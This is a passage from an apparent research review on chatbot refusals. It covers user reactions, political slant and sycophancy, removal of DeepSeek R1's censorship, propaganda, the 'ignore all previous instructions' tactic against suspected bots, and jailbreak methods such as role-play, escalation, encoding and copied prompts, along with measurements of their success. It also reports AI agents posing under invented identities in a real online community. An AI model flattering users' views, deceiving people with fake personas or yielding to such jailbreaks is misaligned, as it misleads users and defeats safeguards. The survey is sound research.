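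The wording of a refusal makes some difference. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate replies to eight requests each. Each request came with an invented motive. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a suggestion of something safer, a vague partial answer or a full answer.

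The motive had almost no effect on the ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched the participant's expectations. Full answers scored best, even when the motive was malicious. Partial answers were the best alternative, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers to companies, and found that current models seldom gave them.

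But their partial answers were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. Participants may have liked them because they didn't notice a refusal, and someone who needed the details would have discovered the omission later. An open partial refusal, like OpenAI's example of declining to copy a doctor's signature but helping with the appeal, is closer to suggesting something safer, which scored worse. The participants were also acting out motives they did not have, so little was at stake for them.

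Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that explaining refusals made them more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. They showed 599 people 18 replies each, a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate than the correct ones. The refusals cited missing or conflicting information, which is probably less irritating than a judgement on the user's request.

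In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. A novelist or nurse who is given the same justification when a harmless request is refused may understandably feel insulted. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a model gives may affect whether people change their behaviour, distrust the model or just rephrase the request, but they did not test this on users.

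This evidence shows that refusals annoy people, but not that annoyed people then try to get around them. Zheng and colleagues' participants could not reply, and Pasch excluded longer conversations partly because the later messages might contain jailbreak attempts.

### Trying again, stopping or going elsewhere

Kireyev studied how users respond to refusals without running an experiment. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, one older model received the same request for a violent speech by a gangster from two users. It refused one, who left, and complied with the other, who kept chatting. By comparing many near-identical requests, Kireyev could estimate how much the refusal itself changed the chance that a user would send another message.

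The logs cover 15 models released up to April 2025, and 13 sets of conversations were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal cut the chance that the user would write again by 3 to 17 percentage points, while the other six showed no clear effect. For the same version of GPT-4o, the chance fell by 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky requests, so the reaction depends partly on who is asking.

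The 13 sets contain about 22,000 conversations that began with a refusal, and in only 3,046 of them, or 14%, did the user send anything more. Some of those messages were blank. An AI model sorted the rest, along with a sample of messages that followed an answer:

| What the next message did | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, rephrased or refined the request | 58% | 83% |
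| Used jailbreak tactics or threats | 20% | 6.5% |
| Changed the subject | 10% | 8% |
| Complained | 8% | 1% |
| Something else, such as thanks | 4% | 2% |

Users repeated or rephrased their request in about 7% of all refused conversations and turned to jailbreak tactics in about 2%. Rephrasing a harmless request counts as circumvention only under the broad definition used in the British survey.

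Jailbreak tactics were more common after a refusal, which is the most direct sign that refusals lead to circumvention. This evidence is weaker than the estimate for leaving, because here Kireyev did not compare people who sent near-identical requests. Models refuse risky requests more often, and the people who send them may be more willing to use jailbreak tactics whatever the reply. Kireyev also studied only requests with at least a slight sign of risk and did not separate mistaken refusals from correct ones, so the 2% could come mostly from people with innocent requests or mostly from people the model was right to refuse.

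In the British survey, a much higher share, 68% of people who had met a refusal, had tried to get around one at least once, about half of them to get specific information. The figure includes anyone who accepted nine refusals and tried to get around the tenth.

The logs also don't show when people start again in a new conversation. In three of the largest sets, between 77% and 84% of near-identical pairs of requests came from the same internet address, so many people evidently sent nearly the same request more than once. Some users who appear to have given up may have done this.

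There is even less evidence that refused users move to another service. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, built a statistical model of users' choices from votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They concluded that strict rules at the companies with the best models allow weaker open-source models to compete for risky requests. The votes show which replies people prefer, but the researchers did not track whether people changed services, so the link between the two is an assumption.

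Switching would often make sense, though, because one company's chatbot can refuse a protein-design question that another's answers in full, and complaining to the first company may achieve little. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, read the rules of 14 generative AI tools and found that they usually gave few details on how to appeal a block. On Reddit, users of such tools were frustrated by mistaken blocks and the poor support that followed.

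## Why do some users want to change a chatbot's political views, and can they?

Users can usually change the political positions a chatbot takes, often without getting around any safeguard. Many chatbots' answers shift a long way when a user mentions being a conservative, and further training can make a model consistently partisan. The main exceptions are a few chatbots that avoid taking sides, and subjects such as climate change, on which most chatbots give every user much the same answer.

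Some users think a chatbot is politically slanted and want to correct it. Others want one that shares their views, or want answers on subjects that a government has censored. Propagandists want large amounts of persuasive text. Some social media users try to override accounts they suspect are political bots, to expose them.

Nobody has counted how many users have each aim, and the British survey of people who push against refusals did not list politics as a possible reason. Many people have had a chance to notice a slant, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 39% of Americans had used AI to understand politics, even if only rarely.

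It is hard to tell whether users want a chatbot to be balanced or to agree with them. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people judged AI output more objective when it matched their own politics. Even a user who sincerely wants to remove a slant may therefore be satisfied only when the chatbot agrees with them.

### How mainstream chatbots lean

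In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) compared GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, with Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center. They asked the model 200 times to answer as an average American would, then checked how closely its answers to 19 questions followed those of left-wing and right-wing respondents.

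Average Americans were also closer to the left-wing respondents on these questions, but GPT-4 exaggerated the tendency. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers rose by 0.75 for each one-point rise in the left-wing answers, compared with 0.45 for the real public. Neither measurably followed the right-wing answers. GPT-4's lean in short essays depended on the theme. Its "general perspective" essays were closer to its left-wing essays on 13 themes, closer to its right-wing essays on four, including US military supremacy, and tied on two.

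Newer models lean the same way on similar tests. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models two political quizzes and 1,540 questions from Pew surveys. All six leaned left on all three tests. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of the survey questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

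A company can also move its chatbot to the right. In July 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, publicly called one of Grok's answers idiotic and released a changed version the next day. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, in tests of seven chatbots, Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since earlier research, though Pew's quiz still placed it among "establishment liberals". The other mainstream chatbots had not shifted noticeably with the change of government in Washington.

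A journal study reported in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) found that models also tend to adopt the perspectives of the companies and countries that build them.

### The objection to questionnaires

Much of this evidence comes from quizzes, and a chatbot's score depends partly on how the tester asks the questions. Wachter and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models gave substantively different answers when choosing from fixed options than when replying in their own words. In their own test, GPT-3.5 could respond freely to 105 political statements, and it avoided a clear position 93% of the time. They concluded that earlier studies had overstated its bias.

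That conclusion goes a little too far, since a reply that avoids agreeing or disagreeing can still favour one side in its choice of facts and words. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also objects to forced choices, but expects bias to appear more subtly in long answers. It therefore combined four measures, one of which compares AI text with the language of Democratic and Republican members of Congress.

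Motoki and colleagues ran 200 rounds, enough to average out randomness, because the average answer settles after about 100. But every round used the same instructions, so the repetitions don't show whether different wording would change the answers. Results may also differ between quizzes and real decisions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 actual Swiss referendums.

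Some findings hold despite the objection. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 26 models that varied the wording of the test. The choice of model still accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores, so the models differed from one another even when the wording changed.

Another problem, which Törnberg and Schimmel raise, is that the questions in a quiz suggest who is probably asking them. When they asked models to describe the person behind the questions, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models gave the Democratic one 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what causes it. But if models do adjust their answers to the person they infer, a quiz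 score is a poor guide to what a particular user will see.

### Uneven refusals

A user may object more to a chatbot's refusals than to its answers. Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT to illustrate each of their themes from a left-wing, a right-wing and a general perspective. It produced every left-wing picture but refused three right-wing ones, on racial equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people. Its stated reason was that such pictures could spread stereotypes, misinformation or bias.

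ChatGPT complied when the researchers asked for a "moderate right-wing perspective" instead. They also used a jailbreak, an indirect request, to get pictures from the original perspective, and found nothing apparently offensive in them. In *Scientists reveal ChatGPT's left-wing bias* (Dolan, 2025), Motoki recalls that the team had first suspected a legitimate reason for the refusals, such as a tendency to generate disturbing images. When the jailbreak produced no such images, they began to ask how the refusals could be fair.

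In this documented case, researchers rather than ordinary users worked around a safeguard because they suspected a political slant. The evidence covers only three themes and one version of ChatGPT in early 2024. The indirect request may also have produced milder pictures than the direct one would have.

Open-weight models show a similar imbalance. Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Will They Go?*, asked 31 of them to write social media posts expressing 90 opinions, from the extreme left to the extreme right. When asked plainly, 29 expressed the left-wing opinions more faithfully. The gap was clear on immigration and LGBTQ rights, where requests for right-wing opinions more often led to weak posts or refusals. Rules against hate speech may explain part of the gap, because an extreme right-wing post on either subject is likely to attack a group of people. The study's scores do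 not distinguish that cause from a political preference.

Timoneda's audit, the newest of these, covers six systems and 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed a political identity through small talk, asked about a subject, then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted a balanced reply that took no position as a refusal, so the word is broader here than in the rest of this section.

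On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position with every kind of user and shifted it towards the user's own, while Google's Gemma 4 took no position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with anyone else, but it did not adopt their view. Grok 4.3 sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers, whereas the older Grok 3 had accommodated liberals too. Conservatives and liberals could both find a chatbot that treated them unevenly, but they would have to see each other's conversations to know.

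The language of a question can matter as much as ideology. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when they were asked in Russian, but only 19% when they were asked in English.

### Telling the chatbot who is asking

Users can shift many chatbots simply by revealing their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 500 most partisan survey questions, changing only a short statement about the asker:

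| What the model learned about the asker | Share of questions on which its answer was closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the above |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. By the study's main measure, the conservative identity moved answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. The models already gave mostly Democratic answers, which left little room to move further left, so this difference does not mean that they favoured conservatives. Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models with the strongest initial lean moved furthest right, which they take as a sign that the models were adapting to the asker. That correlation is suggestive at best, because there are only six models and each one's starting position is used to calculate both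 its lean and its shift. The shift itself is much better established, since it appeared in every model.

Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of the models' replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the training rewards agreement. A user can therefore change a chatbot's politics without meaning to. In Timoneda's audit, Grok even accommodated the user on gun control, which the user had not mentioned before.

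The effect can persist between conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four typically Republican or Democratic opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes. They supplied these through either custom instructions or the memory feature, which stores details about a user for later conversations. Then they opened new conversations and asked eight questions on other subjects.

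Both methods changed the answers. Answers for the Republican profile used "economy" and "local" more often, while those for the Democratic profile used "democracy" and "global" more often. The answers for a user with no profile were most similar to those for the Democratic profile with custom instructions, which fits the left lean found elsewhere. Custom instructions were easier to control than memory, because ChatGPT automatically selected what to remember. It stored nothing after the researchers repeated their statements ten times, and saved an opinion only after a longer discussion.

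The study used three accounts and an older model, GPT-4o, and the researchers judged the answers mainly by reading them. It shows that a profile can affect the framing of unrelated answers, but doesn't reliably measure the size of the effect.

### Giving the chatbot a persona

Assigning a persona changes a model's answers more than revealing the user's identity does, because the persona specifies whose views to express. Bućan and colleagues wrote 12 ideological personas, ranging from moderate to radical, and placed each in the system prompt of seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model answered a 70-question political quiz ten times under each persona and ten times without one.

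The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in answers on economics and 93% on social questions, while the choice of model accounted for under 3%. These shares depend on the design, since the personas were meant to cover the whole political range and a narrower set would have explained less. But if the models had held to their own positions, the choice of model would have accounted for much more of the variation. The models refused about 1% of the time, even when the instructions explicitly allowed them to.

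Earlier studies disagreed about whether models move more easily to the left or to the right. Bućan and colleagues trace the disagreement to where the models start. Suppose a model starts at 65 on a scale from 0 (far right) to 100 (far left). A left-wing persona moves it to 95, and a right-wing persona moves it to 15. It moved 50 points right and only 30 left, so it seems easier to push right. But it ended five points from the far left and 15 from the far right, so it also seems easier to push left. Both descriptions are correct, and neither shows that the model resists moving to one side.

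*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds that longer persona descriptions pushed larger models further towards the economic extremes but made little difference to smaller ones. Language also matters for some models. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested whether models could be steered towards government power or individual rights in English, Romanian and Chinese. Gemma 3 27B could be steered in all three languages, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in some of them.

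A persona is useful to someone who wants a partisan speech or a debate opponent. It is less useful to someone who wants an unslanted answer, because the model is playing a role and returns to its default views when the persona is removed.

### Retraining a model

Fine-tuning makes a new political lean the default. Wachter and colleagues cite two sets of experiments from 2024, by David Rozado and by the makers of PoliTune, as early proof that further training on political material can give a model an ideology. They then made liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and of a very small Llama model themselves, and measured how often each avoided taking a position:

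| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

After training in either direction, the models almost never stayed out of political arguments. Among answers that took a position, each original model fell between its liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and both models are far behind current ones. They could retrain GPT-3.5, a closed model, only because OpenAI offered fine-tuning as a service.

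A user can also change an open-weight model's internal activity while it is running. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) identifies a pattern of this activity in Llama 3.1 8B that corresponds to partisanship. Shifting the pattern reliably reversed the positions in the model's answers and changed their rhetoric and the politicians they mentioned. According to the study, larger models, or models with later safety training, might be harder to change this way.

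Most people who want a chatbot that shares their politics will use one that someone else has made. Gab, a social media company popular with conservatives, offers a model called Arya. In Brookings's tests, Arya scored at the far-right end of Pew's scale and rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20. Nearly all the other chatbots gave both parties 50 or declined to rate them. But Arya changed its answers to 42.5% of the questions when they were repeated, and it often garbled the wording of the options. These results don't establish whether altering a model generally makes it less reliable.

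Truth Search, from Donald Trump's social media company, was less successful as a conservative chatbot. It cited a handful of conservative outlets but still scored on the left in both quizzes, so changing its sources evidently did not change its positions. The search company Perplexity supplies Truth Search's underlying technology, and Brookings found little sign of political retraining. Brookings tested no chatbot designed for the left, so its results can't show whether such a product would work better.

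### Removing state censorship from DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that refused many questions about Chinese politics. Timoneda notes that Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bar content that endangers national unity. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled about 10,030 English prompts that reliably triggered this censorship. Because the researchers searched for such prompts, the total shows how widely the censorship reached, not how often an ordinary user would have encountered it.

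The censorship could also affect answers to business questions. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of asking what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Perplexity wanted to use R1 in its own products, and eWeek quotes Perplexity's team as saying it first had to mitigate the model's "bias and censorship".

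In February 2025 Perplexity published an altered version of DeepSeek-R1 called R1 1776, named for the year of American independence. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity built a classifier to find text about them in several languages, used it to select 40,000 prompts, and fine-tuned R1 on carefully chosen questions and answers.

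Perplexity's page for the model, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human reviewers and AI models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity reports that R1 1776 is "fully uncensored" and performs about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning.

An outside test cast doubt on whether the change would last. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined Perplexity's model after quantization, a routine step that stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Quantization significantly changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers concluded that this undermined claims to have removed the censorship. Someone who runs a compressed copy at home may therefore get a model that behaves differently from the one Perplexity tested.

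Perplexity also calls the model's answers "unbiased", but its published test doesn't establish this because it measured only whether the model evaded questions. A model can answer every question about Taiwan and still favour Beijing's or Washington's account, so Perplexity would have needed a separate test for slant.

### Producing propaganda

A propagandist needs a model that will write large amounts of text for a chosen side, whatever its default opinions. Ruiz and colleagues designed their study with propagandists in mind, so they tested open-weight models. They scored each post from 0 to 1 for how well it expressed the assigned opinion. With a plain request, the average across all 31 models was 0.85, even though many of the opinions were deliberately extreme.

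A propagandist with an open-weight model therefore doesn't need a jailbreak for most political content. Larger models tended to express a narrower range of opinions, but the best scores came from several model families, and a propagandist can choose a compliant model. Attempts to widen the range by jailbreaking had mixed results. Some made models less compliant, and combinations that worked on one model often failed on another. The models' left lean gives left-wing propagandists a slight advantage, but most models also produced usable right-wing posts.

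Producing such text is easier than changing minds with it. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites experiments with more than 19,000 participants in which seven leading models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, especially for Democratic positions. But people in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, while most social media users scroll past most posts.

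One test took place in a real online community without its members' knowledge. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses what AI agents wrote there before objections from moderators and users ended the experiment. The agents claimed professional expertise, described personal traumas, and presented themselves as members of racial, religious or political groups. The members objected mainly to the hidden automation and the invented identities, which would have been deceptive whichever side the agents argued for.

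### Overriding suspected bots

Some social media users turn similar techniques against propaganda. They reply to an account they suspect is an AI bot and try to get it to abandon its instructions and do an absurd task instead. If it does, everyone reading the thread can see that no person is behind the account.

Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026), in *Ignore All Previous Instructions*, call this jailbreaking and propose it as a form of peace-building. In their view, large numbers of hostile posts make people think an opposing group is united against them, and exposing the bots dispels that impression without removing anyone's speech. They add that wrongly accusing a real person does little harm, because the person will only be confused.

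This argument has almost no evidence behind it. The paper's only example is a widely shared screenshot in which an account that had been posting Russian propaganda gives a cupcake recipe when asked. Day and colleagues label the image unverified, and they leave to future research how well the practice works and how it affects public perceptions.

The method can also misidentify accounts. Day and colleagues recognise that a bot that resists the attempt may look human and gain credibility it does not deserve. A person might also post the recipe as a joke and be mistaken for a bot. As companies train models to ignore instructions from strangers, a failed attempt becomes weaker evidence that the account is human.

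"Jailbreaking" only loosely describes the practice, since users usually target the bot operator's instructions rather than safeguards against harm. It is more like prompt injection, because the model belongs to someone else.

### Customisation or circumvention?

One argument for treating a change of viewpoint as ordinary customisation is that OpenAI's rules let users change a model's point of view. By this reasoning, a conservative who tells ChatGPT to argue against gun control and a liberal who tells Grok to argue for abortion rights are doing the same thing, and neither is defeating a safeguard.

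Brookings gives a further reason, although it opposes partisan chatbots. It cites Stanford researchers who argue that perfect neutrality is impossible, because training data contain biases and even a moderate position is a political one. If so, there is no special reason to treat the provider's default as the correct setting, and an adult may choose a partisan chatbot as freely as a partisan newspaper. Governments that require neutrality also have trouble defining it.

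But newspaper readers generally know which side their paper is on. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu warn that a chatbot that adapts to a user's inferred opinions can create an echo chamber without the user noticing. Such a user hasn't chosen a slant and may mistake the chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation. Brookings fears that more partisan chatbots would deepen political division, but it tested only the chatbots' answers, not their effect on users.

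Some political limits also protect people other than the user. OpenAI's ban on persuasion that targets a particular group is meant to protect the people who would receive it, so a campaign that disguises its purpose to get such text is circumventing a safeguard. This applies to campaigns on the left and the right, whether or not a government is paying for them.

Facts are harder to treat as a matter of preference. In Timoneda's audit, five of the six systems kept the same positions on climate change and Nazism whatever the user believed, while Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. A user can legitimately ask for the best case against a carbon tax, but making a chatbot state as fact that people are not warming the planet makes its answers less accurate as well as changing their politics.

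Motoki and colleagues' three pictures fall between these cases. ChatGPT was willing to draw a "moderate" right-wing version, which suggests that the subject was acceptable and the refusals were mistaken. The researchers still jailbroke ChatGPT under the broad definition used in the British survey, but probably not under the narrow one.

R1 1776 is a clearer example of removing a deliberate limit, since the refusals matched what Chinese rules require, so it counts as circumvention in the sense used here. But DeepSeek had released R1 on terms that let others alter and republish it, so Perplexity didn't need to deceive anyone and broke no agreement. People who approve of the result can argue that the limit protected a government from criticism and did nothing for the model's users. To be consistent, they would have to accept the same argument from someone who removed political limits imposed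 by the US government or the EU.

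## What methods do users rely on, and why do those methods work?

Most users who try to get past a safeguard use ordinary language. They claim a good purpose, set the request in a story, work up to it gradually, disguise it, or paste in a prompt that someone else wrote. The usual explanation is that these methods can work because companies train chatbots to be helpful as well as safe, and the safety training covers fewer situations than the model can handle. The best-defended chatbots have become much harder to jailbreak since 2023. But people have also published thousands of models with refusals removed, which leave users few safeguards to get around.

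### Ways of putting the request

The simplest approach is to ask the chatbot to drop its limits, or to give it a reason to. The user may claim authority, a profession or a research project, or say the request is a joke. The claim may be true, but the chatbot can rarely check it. *Interrogating AI* (2024), a study of playful posts about ChatGPT, found 27 in which the user tried to trick the chatbot, mostly to get past a restriction. In 14 of these, the user asked directly for the limits to be removed, often with a well-known persona prompt. In ten, the user changed the stated purpose of the request, and in three, the user changed its language. Posts like these probably overstate how often such attempts succeed, because people are more likely to share a success than a failure.

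Some users set their request in fiction or role-play, where a character supplies the material or the chatbot plays someone with different rules. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 jailbreak prompts from websites and forums. The main types included role-play, false statements of purpose, and requests to imitate an invented AI system with looser rules. Some prompts combined several types.

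In gradual escalation, the user starts with a harmless request and moves towards the forbidden one over several messages. Evidence on how well this works is mixed. When Yu and colleagues briefly tried it, the model stopped cooperating halfway, once the request had become more harmful. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) cites other research in which attacks spread over several messages had a 71% higher success rate. Escalation is hard to tell apart from a normal conversation, since people often begin with a general question and then ask for details.

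Users can also disguise a request by changing its form, for example by switching to another language, using a code or asking for an unusual type of document. They want the model to interpret the request correctly but the safeguard to miss it.

Inie and colleagues sorted their 28 interviewees' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, but few of the hobbyists worked from a plan. They relied on intuition and adjusted as they went, and most kept no organised record of what had worked. One rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool will do, and thought of his methods as a pile of "powders and potions" with unknown effects.

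### How well copied prompts work

Copying a shared prompt takes the least skill, and many people in the chat logs do it. Inie and colleagues call such prompts fragile and observe that particular techniques go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them. A company can train a model to refuse one famous persona, but users can then invent another.

Gasmi and colleagues collected 198 jailbreak techniques that people had shared on Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They altered each one in 71 ways and tested these versions on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only about 2% of the attempts produced harmful content. The models refused 53% outright and gave partial or ambiguous replies to the other 45%.

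Emotional appeals worked best, but they succeeded only 5% of the time. Role-play and claims of expertise succeeded about 3.5% of the time, and codes less often. Only about 12 of the 71 alterations worked more than 2% of the time on more than one family of models, so a prompt written for one chatbot is likely to fail on another.

These figures are rough. Elsewhere the paper reports success rates of 11% to 17% for a smaller batch of tests, which is hard to reconcile with 2% overall. The 2% is also the rate per attempt, and users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who made 35 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance is probably lower, because a model that refuses one version of a request is likely to refuse similar ones. Still, a low success rate per attempt protects much better against a casual user than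 against a persistent one.

### Ninety-two people and a fake news story

Yu and colleagues also watched people invent jailbreaks. Through social media and word of mouth, they recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT, most of them aged 18 to 25. Half rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10, and the researchers classed them as novices. They classed the other half, who rated themselves higher, as experts.

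The researchers asked every participant to get GPT-3.5, then a widely used model, to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. Half of each group could also ask ChatGPT for help writing their prompts.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply making the request, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. All of these attempts failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes to the request, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too.

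Most experts imitated prompts they already knew, often including the names of the invented AI systems. (The paper reports this group as both 41 people and 95% of the experts, which cannot both be right for a group of 46.) Novices came up with similar ideas on their own, and their prompts were more varied, possibly because they had fewer examples in mind. Some presented the fake story as a way to protect people from harm, and all of them got at least one detailed story.

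Experts were more likely to get detailed stories and to succeed in several different ways, while some novices never succeeded. But the study's main finding is that many people with little knowledge of jailbreaking did succeed.

Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12). ChatGPT refused when nine participants asked it to write a whole jailbreak, but it helped others with parts of one. Yu and colleagues conclude that people did well enough without it. With 46 people in each group, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

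The result applies to one request and one old model. A fake news story is a fairly mild request, since a novelist or a teacher might want one, and the safeguards against it are likely to be weaker than those against weapon instructions. The participants rated their own knowledge, and they had an assignment and a $15 gift card to motivate them. The study shows that ordinary people could get past a refusal in 2023 or early 2024 if they tried, but not how many would have tried without those incentives.

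### Two reasons why safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed the standard explanation in *Jailbroken* (2023), which gives two reasons why a model might answer a request that its training should have taught it to refuse.

The first reason these methods work is called "competing objectives". A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but a jailbreak makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean ignoring an instruction or breaking off a text that has a natural continuation. The model answers if its training to be helpful outweighs its training to be safe.

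The conflict is part of the training method. When a company trains a model to be safe, it usually also penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, because it might otherwise lose some of its skill. Training optimises the total score, so a larger gain elsewhere can outweigh a small loss of safety. Wei and colleagues argue that a bigger model or more data would not remove this trade-off.

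The second reason is "mismatched generalization". A model first learns from an enormous range of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples, so it picks up abilities that the safety training doesn't cover. Suppose a model has learned to read an obscure code, but all its safety examples are in plain English. It may understand a harmful request in that code and answer it, because it never learned to refuse requests written that way.

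Roughly speaking, role-play, escalation and claims of purpose exploit the first weakness, and disguise exploits the second. Many jailbreaks probably exploit both. For example, a strange fictional scenario gives the model instructions to follow and may also be unlike anything in its safety training.

Wei and colleagues tested about 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the companies' own red teaming. Asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. But for every request, at least one method got an answer from each model. They then tried the three best methods on 317 new requests, and at least one of the three worked on 96% of the requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

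They also tested the first reason more directly by taking jailbreaks that depended on a conflict between aims and changing the instruction meant to create that conflict. The altered versions did much worse, as the theory predicts.

A fix for one jailbreak method may not protect against others. Anthropic had apparently trained the tested version of Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and it refused all the role-play jailbreaks in the test. But it remained vulnerable to other methods, and the training also led it to refuse a harmless role-play request.

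A more capable model can be easier to jailbreak in some ways. GPT-3.5 could not decode one common text encoding, so disguising a harmful request that way did not work. GPT-4 could decode it and answered some encoded requests that it would have refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot decode a request, for example, cannot tell that it should be blocked.

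The two reasons remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' training data or inner workings, so they could only check whether the models behaved as predicted. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the causes as insufficiently understood, though it called these two the prominent explanation. The hypotheses explain the known methods well but do not predict which request will get through.

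### What has changed since 2023

Companies have added filters and new kinds of safety training, and they now look for jailbreaks more actively and fix them faster. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measured the effect on two systems released six months apart and published the results in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours and a new method on the later one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

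Both attempts eventually succeeded, and by then the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Protection was also uneven. Companies put some of their heaviest safeguards on biological misuse, and Davies (2025), a member of the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking them took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some systems, and the institute found a few harmful requests that models answered without any jailbreak.

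Davies also compared models' general ability with their resistance to jailbreaks and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance). This supports Wei and colleagues' claim that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves. Davies attributes the improvement to companies' work on safeguards.

Some systems resisted more recent tests. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions, trying to make them help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests in July 2026, while FAR.AI got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. All these results concern the most dangerous requests, so they provide little evidence of how hard it now is to get a fake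 news story or a gory scene. The companies have also released newer models since.

Yu and colleagues found that novices often get around safeguards, but that no longer holds everywhere. A beginner who spends an afternoon trying is unlikely to get weapons advice from the best-defended chatbots, but may still get past refusals on less guarded subjects or chatbots.

### Models that no longer refuse

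A user can avoid a chatbot's safeguards by switching to a model that has been modified not to refuse. Publishers usually make these by fine-tuning an open-weight model on examples in which it complies, or by finding the internal activity associated with refusing and suppressing it. The AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can do this cheaply. The original developer cannot repair the modified model later because it does not host it.

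10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of such models, shows how many are in circulation. The researchers searched a popular model-sharing site for pages published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidates. They then had a language model, GPT-5, sort them:

| What the page offered, according to GPT-5 | Pages |
|---|---|
| An original refusal-removed model | 3,471 |
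| A repackaged copy of such a model | 8,164 |
| A blend of models, including a refusal-removed one | 547 |
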